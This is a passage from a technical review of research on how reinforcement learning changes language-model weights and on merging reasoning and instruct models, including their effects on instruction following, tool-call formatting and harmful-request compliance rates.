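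Their theoretical explanation for the rank-1 result is also incomplete. They show that the gradient from a single token is a rank-1 matrix, and the total gradient averages many of these. But an average of rank-1 matrices doesn't generally have rank 1. For example, a matrix with a single 1 in its top-left corner and a matrix with a single 1 in its bottom-right corner both have rank 1, but their average has two equally strong directions. SFT gradients also have this form, yet SFT doesn't produce the rank-1 result.

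### Where updates land

Reinforcement learning is more likely to change some weights than others. Zhu and colleagues compared five models that different developers had trained from DeepSeek's 1.5B model using different data and algorithms. For each pair, they divided the number of weights that had changed in both models by the number that had changed in at least one. In one layer's query matrix, this ratio averaged 0.58, compared with the 0.43 expected if the changes had been independent and random. The changes also formed stripes along particular rows and columns.

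Zhu and colleagues explain the pattern in three parts. First, each training step changes the model's output probabilities only slightly. If K is the limit on that change, in a standard measure called KL divergence, then for small steps the weights can move by at most about

√(2K/μ)

where μ is the lowest sensitivity of the outputs to the weights among the directions in which training moves them. Second, the structure of the pretrained weights steers the update away from their strongest, or "principal", directions. Third, bfloat16 hides the smallest changes.

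The mathematics supports the first part better than the second. Zhu and colleagues prove that any small update, including one from SFT, can only slightly rotate a matrix's strongest directions or change their strengths. They found much more rotation after SFT, but SFT updates are usually much larger.

Zhu and colleagues also checked individual weights. They simplified each original matrix to its strongest directions and marked the largest entries as principal weights. Reinforcement learning had changed these less often than chance would predict, and had changed weights close to zero more often. Rounding would produce the same pattern even if training moved every weight equally. A movement of 0.00002 is enough to change the stored value of a weight of 0.001, but usually not of a weight of 0.1. When they excluded principal weights that were close to zero, the overlap with the changed weights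 fell further. But the remaining weights were larger, so rounding would hide even more of their changes.

Training only selected weights is a better test of which ones matter than counting changes after training. Zhu and colleagues trained DeepSeek's 1.5B model with different sets of weights frozen and measured average accuracy on four mathematics tests.

| Weights trained | Share of weights | After 320 steps | After 500 steps |
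|---|---|---|---|
| All | 100% | 57.4% | 58.6% |
| Principal only | 50% | 53.8% | 55.4% |
| Non-principal only | 50% | 55.4% | 56.9% |
| Close to zero only | 59% | 56.7% | 57.8% |
| Non-principal or close to zero | 74% | 56.2% | 58.4% |
| Random | 74% | 55.3% | 56.9% |

The principal weights were the least useful to train, but they trailed an equal number of non-principal weights by only about 1.5 points. Training only the principal weights still raised the 2024 AIME score from 30.2% to 34.1% between steps 320 and 500. These results support a preference for certain weights, but they don't suggest that the others can't improve reasoning.

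### Training a random 1%

Adewuyi, Okibe and Ivanov (2026), in *The Multiple Ticket Hypothesis*, went further and ignored the model's structure. They chose 1% of the weights in every matrix at random, froze the rest, and trained Qwen2.5 models of 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters with GRPO on mathematics problems or a name-sorting task. They repeated this with 20 random selections, nearly all of which matched or beat full training. Any two selections shared almost no weights, with an overlap of 0.005 on Zhu and colleagues' measure, as expected by chance.

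Training worked about equally well with 0.05% of the weights. It became much worse at 0.01% and collapsed below that. With the same number of trainable weights, random selections spread across layers did better than selections confined to the first or last layer.

The smaller selections needed much higher learning rates, which suggests a simple reason why they work. For a small step, the improvement in the training objective is roughly the sum of each weight's movement times its gradient, g. If AdamW moves every weight by about the learning rate η in the helpful direction, the improvement is about

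η × (|g₁| + |g₂| + …)

A random 1% of the weights has about 1% of that sum, so a learning rate 100 times higher compensates. Adewuyi and colleagues raised theirs from 0.000001 to 0.0001 for 1% of the weights and to 0.001 for 0.1%, exactly as the formula predicts. Performance dropped at about 0.01% of the weights, where the formula would require a learning rate of 0.01. That is a large step compared with most weights in a language model, so the approximation should start to fail there.

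The same reasoning applies to the comparison by Zhu and colleagues. They appear to have kept the learning rate fixed, so training fewer weights also slowed progress. This could explain part of the gap between training a random 74% of the weights and training all of them, but not the gap between principal and non-principal selections of equal size.

Adewuyi and colleagues offer a more formal explanation, in which only a few directions of change affect the model's behaviour and almost any large enough set of weights can produce them. They estimated from the gradients of 150 training steps that about 44 directions account for most of the variation. But 150 gradients can't span more than 150 directions, so a longer run or more varied tasks might give a much higher estimate.

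The experiments were small, with 100 to 150 training steps and answers capped at 2,048 tokens, far shorter than the chains of thought in the Qwen3 reasoning models. The models also collapsed during training more often than when all weights were trainable. Adewuyi and colleagues suggest that harder and more varied tasks may require training more weights. The effect may not be specific to reinforcement learning, since in earlier work they cite, training a random 0.001% of the weights matched full SFT on language-understanding tasks.

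### Does the location of an update show the location of a skill?

The location of a weight change may not show which weights the solution uses. Suppose a network multiplies its input by a and then by b, and both are 1. Training could double the output by changing either a or b to 2 and leaving the other at 1. Either way, the network computes the same function and uses both weights, though only one has changed. Which one changed depends on how training found the solution.

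Zhu and colleagues rotated some of the attention matrices or reordered the attention heads in two layers of Qwen3-4B-Base, without changing the model's outputs. They then trained this model and an unmodified copy with reinforcement learning and compared which weights the training changed in each. The overlap fell to chance in the altered layers but stayed high elsewhere. Both copies started with the same abilities, so the positions of the changed weights must depend partly on how the matrices happen to represent those abilities.

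Separate training runs can change many of the same weights and still move them in unrelated directions. Ye and colleagues trained a rank-1 adapter, which freezes the original weights and learns one added rank-1 matrix per layer. The adapter had almost no overall similarity to the rank-1 component of an ordinary reinforcement-learning update, although the output vectors aligned better than the input vectors did. In *Sparsity Curse*, updates from two reinforcement-learning runs that started from the same model were also nearly perpendicular in almost every layer, and merging such models often lowered their accuracy.

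Grafts come closer to locating a skill because they test which changes a finished model needs. But a failed graft may only mean that the changed layers no longer work with the unchanged ones. The strong interactions between the thirds of Qwen3-4B make this likely.

The random selections give the most direct evidence on whether reasoning training reuses existing structure. A scattered 1% of the weights can't form a separate mechanism for solving problems, so any improvement has to work through the 99% that stayed frozen. For reinforcement learning on short mathematics problems, this favours the view that training mostly redirects what the model already has. It doesn't settle whether the redirected parts can combine into a procedure the model could not carry out before. The result also doesn't extend to distillation, which makes much larger changes to almost every weight.

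## When do merging and transplanting fail?

Merging two models trained separately by reinforcement learning from the same checkpoint lowered accuracy in one set of experiments but worked well in several others. The angle between the updates doesn't explain the difference, because merges of nearly perpendicular updates have both failed and succeeded. Failure is more likely with large weight changes, very small models and, for plain averaging, long training. Some reported failures may come from how researchers measured them.

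### Two RL-trained models from one checkpoint

RL leaves most stored weights unchanged, so two RL-trained models should rarely make conflicting changes to the same weight. In *Sparsity Curse*, Wu, Li and colleagues tested whether this makes them easy to merge. They merged two RL-trained models and, separately, two SFT-trained models, all published models that different developers had trained from Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Besides plain averaging, they tried methods such as task arithmetic (adding both weight differences to the starting checkpoint), DARE (dropping changes at random) and TIES. TIES drops the smallest changes and, where the models moved a weight in opposite directions, follows the larger change.

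| Model | RL pair: GSM8K | RL pair: MATH | SFT pair: GSM8K | SFT pair: MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting checkpoint | 86.0% | 71.5% | 86.0% | 71.5% |
| First parent | 87.3% | 72.5% | 86.8% | 71.5% |
| Second parent | 90.8% | 80.1% | 86.2% | 45.5% |
| Plain average | 82.4% | 63.0% | 94.2% | 71.9% |
| Task arithmetic | 78.7% | 54.3% | 92.0% | 71.3% |
| TIES | 74.9% | 55.0% | 90.9% | 71.1% |
| DARE | 83.2% | 63.4% | 95.5% | 72.3% |
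| SAR-Merging (their repair) | 86.6% | 70.8% | | |

On GSM8K, the RL parents average 89.1%, and the four standard merges of these models score 6 to 14 points lower. The SFT parents average 86.5%, and their merges score 4 to 9 points higher. On MATH, the SFT merges mostly recover accuracy lost in training. One parent had lost 26 points, and merging brought accuracy back to about the starting level.

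Wu, Li and colleagues merged three pairs of 7B RL models with five standard methods. On both tests, all 15 merged models scored below the checkpoint both parents started from. Merging damaged abilities the model had before RL, so these results are weak evidence about whether RL built anything new.

They found that the two RL updates had a cosine similarity close to zero in nearly every layer. They suggest that the randomness of RL leads each run to its own "shortcut", while SFT runs settle in a broad, shared region. They don't show cosine similarities for the SFT pairs, so half of this comparison is missing. They also mapped one layer's activity in 1.5B models. The merged SFT model lay in a region common to the SFT models, while the merged RL model lay in an unstable gap, where their measure of curvature was positive (0.139). But one of the RL parents also had positive curvature (0.027),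 even though it works.

Merging can also fail when the two models' updates rarely oppose each other. In the RL pair above, both models changed the same 11.5% of the weights and moved about half of those in opposite directions, as chance would predict. In a 1.5B pair, with one model trained on mathematics and the other on programming, both changed the same 18.5% of the weights but moved only a tenth of those in opposite directions. The standard merges of this pair still scored between 10% and 16% on HumanEval, compared with 33% and 37% for the parents.

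Wu, Li and colleagues propose a repair, SAR-Merging, which adds the two models' changes to a weight wherever they agree. Where they conflict, it keeps the change from the model whose outputs are more sensitive to that weight, estimated from a few sample problems. It then randomly drops some of the smaller changes that only one model made and enlarges the rest. This recovers most of the loss, but on MATH all three repaired 7B merges still score below the starting checkpoint.

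The scores themselves may be part of the problem. The 1.5B programming model scores 57.3% on MATH but only 4.8% on GSM8K, which is much easier, so the grader probably couldn't read most of its GSM8K answers. If two parents present their answers differently, a merged model could mix the styles and lose points without reasoning any worse. The contrast between RL and SFT is also less clear at 1.5B. Some RL merges beat their parents' average on GSM8K, and every SFT merge fell below its parents' average on MATH. (Plain averages of two different RL pairs have identical scores on both tests, which looks like a copying error.)

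### Why perpendicular updates can interfere

If a model's output were a linear function of its weights, each update would have the same effect with or without the other. In a real network, two updates δ_A and δ_B also have a joint effect that neither has alone:

f(θ₀ + δ_A + δ_B) − f(θ₀ + δ_A) − f(θ₀ + δ_B) + f(θ₀) ≈ δ_AᵀHδ_B

As before, H is the matrix of second derivatives of the output f. If δ_A and δ_B have a cosine similarity of zero, δ_Aᵀδ_B is zero, but δ_AᵀHδ_B can still be large.

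This can ruin a merge, as in the earlier network that multiplies its input by a and then by b, both initially 1. Suppose one training run doubles the output by changing a to 2 and another does so by changing b to 2. The updates, (1, 0) and (0, 1), are perpendicular and change different weights. Adding both updates gives a model that multiplies its input by 4, and averaging the two trained models gives one that multiplies it by 1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25. The joint effect is 4 − 2 − 2 + 1 = 1.

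As with transplants, the joint effect is at most ‖δ_A‖ ‖δ_B‖ M, so small updates should interfere less than large ones. This makes the *Sparsity Curse* results harder to explain, because RL updates are usually small. RL-trained models can also tolerate a lot of unrelated weight movement, as Wei and colleagues' extrapolated checkpoints did.

### RL merges that work

A better-controlled experiment gave the opposite result. Ren, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Enough is as good as a feast*, trained Llama-3.1-8B on each of five tasks (mathematics, programming, instruction following, logic puzzles and ranking), once with SFT and once with GRPO, then merged pairs of models trained on different tasks. With TIES, the GRPO models' average score on their own tasks fell from 72.2% to 67.1%, a relative loss of 7%. The SFT models' average fell from 65.1% to 49.9%, a relative loss of 23%. (The paper gives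 19%, but its average for the unmerged SFT models doesn't match the five scores beside it.) RL models also lost less than SFT models with two other RL algorithms and at sizes of 3 and 24 billion parameters.

Update size probably explains much of the difference. The SFT updates for mathematics and programming had sizes of 6.50 and 7.75, while the GRPO updates had sizes of 0.78 and 0.71. The limit on the joint effect of two updates scales with the product of their sizes, so it is about 90 times lower for GRPO if the curvature is similar.

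Ren and colleagues give several reasons why RL updates stay small. The model learns from its own answers, which are already likely under its current weights. Fine-tuning on the model's own successful answers, without RL, also gave smaller updates than ordinary SFT (2.36 for mathematics). RL's training signal also weakens as the model improves. In GRPO, if a model solves a problem with probability p, the average strength of the signal per answer is 2√(p(1 − p)), a factor that SFT lacks. It falls from 1 at p = 50% to 0.44 at 95%.

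Merging hurt the SFT model because of the direction of the other model's update, not just the size of the change. A random change as large as the one merging caused had little effect on either kind of model, while moving an SFT model towards the merge clearly lowered its score.

Averaging can also fail because it halves each update. On logic puzzles, the GRPO model's score fell from 85.2% to 37.8% with plain averaging but only to 60.7% with task arithmetic. The merged model may have done worse because it kept too little of the puzzle training, rather than because that training conflicted with the other task.

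Ren and colleagues trained all their RL models with one recipe, while Wu, Li and colleagues used models from different developers, whose prompts and answer formats may have differed. This difference could explain the conflicting results, but neither group tested this explanation.

In another experiment, nearly perpendicular RL updates merged without much trouble. McClendon (2026), in *When Model Merging Rivals Joint Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning*, trained two versions of Qwen3-8B on AppWorld, a test in which a model operates simulated apps. One version trained on easy tasks and the other on medium ones. Training changed only low-rank adapters, which are small additions to the frozen weights. The cosine similarity between the two updates rose from 0.002 early in training to about 0.10, which is still close to perpendicular but well above the value for random adapters of the same shape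 (less than 0.0001). Two checkpoints from the same run had a similarity of about 0.8.

The two merges completed 14.3% and 15.5% of the tasks, compared with 12.5% and 13.7% for the specialists and 16.1% for a model trained on both sets. With 168 test tasks and one training run per model, these differences are within the noise. But on a finer score that gives credit for partly completed tasks, the merges did worse than the jointly trained model, scoring 0.45 and 0.46 against its 0.54. Their scores were almost exactly the average of the specialists' 0.38 and 0.52. *To Mix or To Merge* (2026) reports comparable performance from merging separate RL specialists and training one model on all their tasks.

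### Does shared ancestry guarantee a good path?

Researchers often assume that the line between two models with a common ancestor has no loss barrier. *System 1&2 Synergy* (Yang et al.) gives a circular proof of this for instruct and reasoning models. It starts from an earlier finding that models fine-tuned from one checkpoint stay in the same basin, a connected region of low loss, and then assumes that the basin is approximately convex. A region is convex if the line between any two of its points stays inside it, so the proof assumes what it sets out to show.

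Their definition of a barrier is also lenient. They count one only if the loss rises above the worse endpoint's, so a mix as bad as the worse model passes. As further evidence, they report that the weights of their Qwen3-4B instruct and reasoning models have a cosine similarity above 0.99 in every layer. That shows only that the difference between the models is small relative to their weights. Two models whose weights have equal norms could differ by 14% of that norm and still have a similarity of 0.99. In Lan and colleagues' DARE test, random noise of about 8% was enough to wreck such a model.

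The same paper includes a companion proof that accuracy never falls as λ rises, under assumptions about how smoothly mixes behave. The paper's results contradict this, since the 4B mix at λ = 0.7 beats the reasoning model (λ = 1).

Direct measurements of loss between reasoning-trained models are rare. In *Weight-Space Geometry of Offline Reasoning Training*, Nikolich, Kiselev and colleagues (2026) trained adapters for Qwen3-4B-Instruct with six methods, all on the same set of mathematics solutions from a stronger model. Several pairs connect smoothly. The loss changes steadily in one direction between SFT and an offline version of GRPO, and between offline GRPO and RIFT, which weights each solution by its reward. They report a "sharp" barrier on the line from RIFT to DPO, which learns from pairs of better and worse answers, with losses of 3.82, 7.06 and 8.64.

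The last of these figures is the DPO model's loss, and none of the printed losses is higher, so they show no barrier by Yang and colleagues' definition. The usual formula gives a barrier of about 3.2, but all of it comes from the gap between the endpoints, since RIFT's loss is only 2.25.

The loss is also a poor guide to ability here. The DPO model has the highest loss of the six but the best GSM8K accuracy, at 93.5% compared with 87–88% for the others. Nikolich and colleagues calculated the loss on the correct final answer placed directly after the question, and they warn that this measure depends on answer length. On AIME problems that it solves, the DPO model writes a median of 5,100 characters, compared with 1,100 for SFT. A model that normally works through a problem first will give an immediate answer a low probability, even if it would reach that answer after working through the problem.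 Nikolich and colleagues still conclude that interpolation destroys the solution, but they support this with losses rather than the accuracy of the mixed models.

A simpler explanation for the rising loss may be that interpolation restores the instruct model's tendency to work through a problem before answering. The DPO update is about 13 times smaller than the SFT update, so the DPO model is very close to the instruct model and almost matches its 94.0% on GSM8K. Interpolating from RIFT to DPO is therefore nearly the same as interpolating from RIFT back to the instruct model it was trained from.

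The same experiments show again that nearly perpendicular updates can be compatible. The updates from two SFT runs with different random seeds had a cosine similarity as low as 0.07, yet interpolating between the runs changed the loss by only 0.004 at the midpoint. The adapters read from different input directions because their random initializations differed, but they wrote to nearly the same output directions.

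Clearer counterexamples to the shared-ancestry claim come from other kinds of model. Juneja, Bansal and colleagues (*Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies*, 2022) fine-tuned pretrained models to classify text and found large loss barriers between some models trained on the same task. The models formed clusters, with low-loss paths within each cluster and barriers between clusters. Tests on specially designed sentences showed that models in different clusters used different strategies.

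*Mechanistic Mode Connectivity* (2022) trained image classifiers on pictures with an artificial cue to the right answer, then fine-tuned them on pictures without it. Fine-tuning with a large enough learning rate produced a barrier between a model and its own fine-tuned version.

Among reasoning models, the halfway 1.5B mix that collapsed on GSM8K is a counterexample in accuracy, though nobody reported its loss.

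### Extreme activations

Some merging failures may start in a model's activations, the numbers its layers pass on. *Outlier Matters* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared Qwen2.5-Math-7B with DeepSeek's distilled reasoning version. Activations more than five times the mean were counted as outliers. Given the same text, the reasoning model produced larger extreme activations than the base, and its outliers were most common in the first and last layers.

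If a merging conflict changes one extreme activation, it could disturb a whole layer, because these models repeatedly divide activations by their root mean square (their overall size). Suppose the activations are 1, 1, 1 and 9. The root mean square is 4.6, so each 1 becomes 0.22. If merging reduces the 9 to 5, the root mean square falls to 2.6 and each 1 becomes 0.38, about 70% more. Later layers then receive inputs that neither parent model would have produced.

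Zhu, Li and colleagues tested the idea less directly. They divided the reasoning model's weights in selected layers by a number slightly above 1 before merging, which improved the merged model within a certain range. Their final method chooses this number for each layer as

s = √(max|W_R| / max|W_B|)

where W_R and W_B are the layer's weights in the reasoning model and the base. This step added about 1.2 points to average accuracy over six mathematics tests. For comparison, ordinary task arithmetic had lost 4.7 points relative to the reasoning model.

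Accuracy fell much faster when the reasoning model's share was reduced in layers with many outliers than in layers with few. Setting each layer's share according to its outliers gave 54.9% accuracy, compared with 53.6% for equal shares and 52.7% for random ones.

None of these results isolates the effect of the outliers. Dividing a weight matrix by s shrinks all of its outputs, and the formula for s uses the largest weights rather than the largest activations. The layers with the most outliers are also the first and last ones, which might be sensitive for other reasons. The best version of the full method scored 57.4%, 2.5 points above its closest counterpart, but 2.2 of those points came from solving four more AIME problems. A cleaner test would be to replace only the extreme activations in a merged model with those of the reasoning parent and check whether accuracy recovers.

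### Small models and long training

Merging a base model with a distilled reasoning model has worked worst for very small models. Zhu and Li note in their survey that 1.5B models struggle to gain long reasoning this way. Later methods have done better. At 1.5B, Xia's layer-by-layer merge solved 20% of the 2024 AIME problems, the same as the reasoning model and twice as many as the earlier ACM method, though 20% is only six problems.

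At 32B, even simple merging methods produce models that score fairly close to their parents. Zhu, Li and colleagues merged Qwen2.5-32B with two reasoning models by task arithmetic, and the merged model scored 3 to 7 points below the better parent on three tests. Larger models don't always merge better, though. The RL merges in *Sparsity Curse* failed more consistently at 7B than at 1.5B.

Longer training moves models further apart. McClendon's updates grew about fourfold during training, which raises the limit on their joint effect about sixteenfold. In *Are we Merging the Right Models?*, Kozodoi, Afolabi and Butler (2026) studied how training length affects merging in Qwen 3.5 models of 0.8, 2 and 4 billion parameters. They used SFT to train adapters for mathematics, programming, instruction following, multilingual questions and safety, and saved checkpoints at a quarter to five times the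 training length that gave the lowest validation loss. They then merged the five adapters at each length.

The average loss barrier between specialists grew steadily with training but stayed below 0.35. Plain averaging worked best with specialists trained for less than the usual length, and it lost 14 to 23 points by the longest training length. TIES worked best with overtrained specialists, gaining 2.5 to 8.7 points over its scores at the usual stopping point. Kozodoi and colleagues think TIES removes much of the noise from overtraining by discarding small and conflicting changes, while averaging keeps all of that noise.

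So a barrier that grows with training doesn't always make merging worse. This result may depend on their setup, since they cite an earlier study in which overtraining smaller models (CLIP and T5) hurt TIES as well. Their specialists were also trained on different tasks using ordinary SFT data, so the best training length for merging long-reasoning models could differ.

### What can a failed merge show?

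Broken output format is the easiest explanation to check. Researchers can let the merged model finish its reasoning, add the closing marker and a request for the final answer, and grade the answer by hand or with a parser that accepts more formats. If accuracy recovers, the merge preserved the model's ability to reason. Loss measurements need a similar correction, which is to place the answer after a fixed worked solution instead of directly after the question. The GSM8K scores in *Sparsity Curse* and the supposed barrier to the DPO model both need this kind of check.

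The parents may also use the same mechanism in different coordinates. One can test this by reordering, rotating or rescaling one parent's weights without changing its outputs, then merging again. In the two-weight network, the parents are (2, 1) and (1, 2). Halving the first parent's first weight and doubling its second gives (1, 2), which still doubles the input and now matches the other parent, so averaging works. Reordering neurons is unlikely to help closely related models, since Horoi and colleagues found that the neurons in their two Llama models were all already in matching positions. Rotation and rescaling could still help.

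If neither correction helps, the parents may solve problems by different mechanisms. Researchers can test this with problems on which the candidate mechanisms would give different answers, as Juneja and colleagues did with their test sentences. For mathematics, they could add a wrong hint or an irrelevant number and compare the mistakes each parent makes. Different patterns of mistakes would support this explanation but wouldn't show whether either mechanism is new. To find that out, researchers would have to give the same problems to the checkpoint both models started from.

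## What happens to instruction following and safety?

Instruction following and safe behaviour can coexist with reasoning in one model, but a plain merge often damages them. Merges do better when they protect the tokens that close a chain of thought or open a tool call. Evidence on safety is limited. A few studies report how often a merge of an instruct and a reasoning model complies with harmful requests, but none seems to have measured this in small steps of λ.

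### Adding instruction following to a reasoning model

Reasoning models often ignore instructions about the form of an answer. *RAIN-Merging* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tries to fix this by adding an instruct model's weight difference to a reasoning model, the reverse of the usual transplant. Its main experiment merges Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct into DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B.

They first compared the strongest directions of the instruction and reasoning differences in each matrix. On a scale from 0 (perpendicular) to 1 (identical), the similarity was below 0.1 in every matrix, so they expected the two abilities to hardly interfere. Yet when they simply added the instruction difference, 6.4% of responses on IFEval lacked the closing marker. Perpendicular updates can still have a joint effect, as the earlier two-weight network showed.

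Their remedy, null-space projection, removes the part of the instruction update that would affect the markers. A weight matrix W turns an input h into the output Wh, so an update Δ changes that output by Δh. Huang and colleagues ran the reasoning model on 150 worked solutions and recorded each matrix's inputs at the marker tokens. They then removed the part of Δ that acts on those inputs, so that Δh = 0 for each of them, and kept the rest.

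For example, suppose one row of Δ is (3, 1) and the input at the marker is (1, 1). The row would add 3 + 1 = 4 to the output. Subtracting the row's component along the input, (2, 2), leaves (1, −1), which adds nothing for that input. For a different input, such as (2, 0), the reduced row still adds 2, so the update can change the model's behaviour on other inputs. If each worked solution supplies an opening and a closing marker, the method protects 300 inputs. Many matrices in the 7B model take inputs of 3,584 numbers, so most directions remain available to the update.

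The protection is only approximate, because attention at a marker also reads from earlier tokens, and the update can still change what those tokens pass on. Still, the shift in the model's probabilities around the markers (measured as KL divergence) fell from 0.1224 to 0.0065, and every response had the closing marker.

A second step scales the update separately for each attention head. Heads that attend to an instruction mainly while the model writes the words that instruction governs get more of the update, and heads that also attend to it during unrelated words get less. The table gives average scores on four tests of instruction following and on a group of reasoning and general tests.

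| Model | IFEval | Instruction following | Reasoning and general ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruct model | 70.4 | 52.9 | 43.3 |
| Reasoning model | 55.5 | 44.1 | 51.0 |
| Plain addition | 60.4 | 46.0 | 49.6 |
| SFT on the same small data set | 62.5 | 45.1 | 49.5 |
| Projection only | | 46.6 | 54.9 |
| Scaling only | | 47.6 | 52.4 |
| Both steps | 63.2 | 48.1 | 55.6 |

The full method closes 45% of the gap in instruction following. The IFEval score is somewhat weaker evidence, because Huang and colleagues used 365 examples built from IFEval to choose the scaling. But scores also rose by 2 to 3 points on each of the other three instruction tests. The method also raised average scores in models with 1.5, 8, 14 and 32 billion parameters, by 0.9 to 3.2 points for instruction following and 2.5 to 3.9 points for reasoning.

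Surprisingly, the merged model's reasoning scores rose above those of both parents. On GPQA, it answered 54.5% of the questions correctly, compared with 44.4% for the reasoning model. Huang and colleagues suggest that following instructions better improves the chain of thought, but their measurements suggest that the merged model may mostly have become better at reporting the conclusion it had reached. When a language model graded the GPQA responses from 0 to 5, the score for the reasoning's internal coherence barely changed after merging (from 3.53 to 3.56), while the score for how well the reasoning supported the answer rose from 3.76 to 4.26.

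On mathematics problems with checkable instructions, the reasoning model both got the answer right and followed the instructions 12.6% of the time, compared with 20.5% for the merged model. Nearly all of that gain came from better instruction following, since accuracy on the mathematics alone rose by only one point. The instruct model scored 19.8%, though it was much less accurate on the mathematics.

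### Adding reasoning to a coding agent

In *CRANE*, Zhu, Pavuluri and colleagues (2026) worked in the other direction, adding parts of a reasoning difference to instruct models that act as coding agents. These agents read files, edit them and run tests by writing tool calls in a strict format. The researchers used two instruct–reasoning pairs, Qwen3-30B-A3B and the larger Qwen3-Next-80B-A3B.

CRANE changes the difference in three steps. It first keeps the larger half of the entries in each tensor and doubles them. It then estimates how much moving each weight towards the reasoning model would lower the loss on reasoning text from the reasoning model and on tool-use text from the instruct model. Each estimate is −gδ, where g is the slope of that loss and δ is the weight's difference. A weight's score is the smaller of its two estimates, or zero if either is negative, and these scores set how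 strongly each block of weights moves. Finally, a softer form of null-space projection reduces changes that would affect the symbols used in chat templates and tool calls.

The tool-use estimate may be noisy because the gradient of a model's loss averages zero on text sampled from its own unmodified probabilities. Any useful signal has to come from how the researchers selected the examples and tokens. Still, removing this step lowered the 30B model's score by 8.8 points on Roo-Eval, a set of 195 programming exercises in five languages.

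| Model | Roo-Eval, 30B | Roo-Eval, 80B | SWE-bench, 30B | SWE-bench, 80B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruct | 46.7% | 72.8% | 21.6% | 33.6% |
| Reasoning | 34.9% | 35.4% | 9.4% | 25.0% |
| Task arithmetic | 47.2% | 78.5% | 21.8% | 33.8% |
| CRANE without format protection | 51.3% | 77.9% | 18.8% | 35.0% |
| CRANE | 66.2% | 81.5% | 24.4% | 36.0% |

Format protection mattered most for the smaller model. Without it, template and tool-call symbols leaked into the text in 118 of the 195 Roo-Eval exercises, compared with 3 for the full method. On SWE-bench, the version without format protection did worse than the unmodified instruct model.

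The large gain on Roo-Eval is probably somewhat inflated, because Zhu, Pavuluri and colleagues tuned CRANE's settings on that test. They used the same settings on other tests, where the gains were smaller. CRANE fixed 14 more issues than the instruct model at 30B and 12 more at 80B. On Terminal-Bench, a set of 89 command-line tasks, success on a single try rose from 5.4% to 7.6% at 30B and from 13.5% to 14.8% at 80B.

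It is also unclear how much of this is long chain-of-thought reasoning. On Roo-Eval, the 30B CRANE model produced 5% more text than the instruct model, while the reasoning model produced 2.7 times as much. In one example, the instruct model edited a file before reading the tests and then got stuck in failed tool calls. The CRANE model read the specification first and recovered after a partial failure. So the weight difference between the reasoning and instruct models seems to contain changes to planning and recovery that work without the reasoning model's verbosity, even though that model is a poor coding agent.

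Ordinary training, in this case fine-tuning adapters on about 800 successful agent turns, didn't give the same result. With three tries per exercise, the model trained on the reasoning model's turns solved 95 exercises with the reasoning included and 77 without it, compared with 125 for the instruct model and 162 for CRANE. The training runs were small, so they don't show what a full distillation could achieve.

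### Knowledge and safety scores after rank-1 extraction

If one direction of a reinforcement-learning update can reproduce most of the gain in mathematics, the other directions might have other effects. Ye and colleagues tested this on published models by replacing each finished update once with a scaled-up version of its rank-1 component. The table shows scores before and after the replacement.

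| Model | SafetyBench | MMLU | MMLU-Pro | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-R1 | 77.4 → 73.2 | 74.3 → 71.2 | 52.9 → 49.6 | 78.2 → 74.6 |
| DeepMath-Zero-7B | 82.3 → 78.5 | 78.0 → 74.8 | 60.1 → 57.2 | 38.7 → 31.6 |
| Qwen2.5-32B-DAPO | 86.6 → 82.2 | 86.5 → 83.4 | 68.3 → 64.5 | 53.4 → 46.7 |
| Qwen3-8B-DAPO-Math | 54.9 → 51.1 | 76.6 → 73.9 | 62.4 → 58.9 | 52.0 → 55.0 |
| Llama3.1-8B-Thinking-R1 | 45.2 → 66.1 | 61.5 → 67.8 | 35.4 → 41.9 | 60.9 → 57.7 |

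SafetyBench uses multiple-choice questions to test whether a model can pick the safe answer. It does not test whether the model refuses harmful requests, so a four-point change may be weak evidence of a change in real behaviour.

Ye and colleagues conclude that the discarded directions preserve abilities other than reasoning, but the scores for Qwen2.5-7B suggest a different explanation. The instruct version, probably the starting point of Qwen2.5-7B-R1, scores 78.3 on SafetyBench without any reinforcement-learning update, so the discarded directions can't be the source of that ability. More likely, enlarging a single direction several-fold does some damage that the full update avoids. The other directions might also offset side effects of the first one. Adding the rank-1 component at its original size would help separate these possibilities.

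The exception is the Llama model, whose score rises by 21 points. Its developers trained it from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with SFT, then GRPO, then SFT on chains of thought. Ye and colleagues think the SFT caused some forgetting, which the extraction partly reversed. That is plausible, but the extraction starts from the instruct model's weights and adds only one direction per matrix. This discards most of what the three stages changed, so the instruct model's behaviour should largely return. The table has no score for the unmodified Llama instruct model, so it can't show whether the rank-1 component contributed to the recovery.

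Answer format could be another cause. The three scores that rose all come from multiple-choice tests, and a model that writes long chains of thought may fail to give its choice in a readable form. Ye and colleagues also say it is hard to guarantee that the extracted model keeps its reasoning ability. If the model lost most of that ability, its higher safety score would only show that it still behaves like an instruct model.

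### Harmful compliance in merged models

*ReasonAny* comes closest to measuring safety along an interpolation line. It fine-tuned instruct models on safety examples, then merged them with DeepSeek's distilled reasoning models. It measured how often each model complied with the harmful requests in HarmBench, as judged by a classifier.

| Model family | Safety-tuned parent | Reasoning parent | Plain average | Task arithmetic | TIES | ReasonAny |
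|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 8% | 46% | 31% | 40% | 2% | 8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2% | 30% | 4% | 16% | 20% | 2% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 6% | 21% | 10% | 9% | 56% | 3% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 4% | 26% | 6% | 11% | 46% | 4% |

At 14B and 32B, the plain averages are nearly as safe as their safety-tuned parents, but they are weak at reasoning. They solved 13% and 17% of the 2024 AIME problems, slightly fewer than those parents and far fewer than the reasoning models, which solved 63% and 73%. The averages may have stayed safe mainly because they still behaved like the instruct models.

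A merged model can also comply with harmful requests more often than either parent. The 14B TIES model complied with 56% of requests, compared with 6% and 21% for its parents, and it still solved 80% of GSM8K problems. The 7B TIES model complied with only 2%, but it also solved fewer than 1% of GSM8K problems. Its low compliance rate isn't evidence of safety, because the classifier doesn't count incoherent text as harmful help. Safety scores for merged models should therefore be reported with capability scores.

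ReasonAny provides the best evidence that a merged model can keep both safety and long reasoning. It selects the 5% of reasoning weights to which the loss on reasoning text is least sensitive and the 5% of safety weights to which the loss on safety text is most sensitive. It discards any weights on both lists and adds the remaining selected weights to the pretrained base. The merged 32B model solved 57% of AIME problems and complied with 4% of harmful requests. But some of the capability scores look copied. At 7B, each of the six competing methods has the same GSM8K score, apart from rounding, whether the merge includes a safety model or a medical one.

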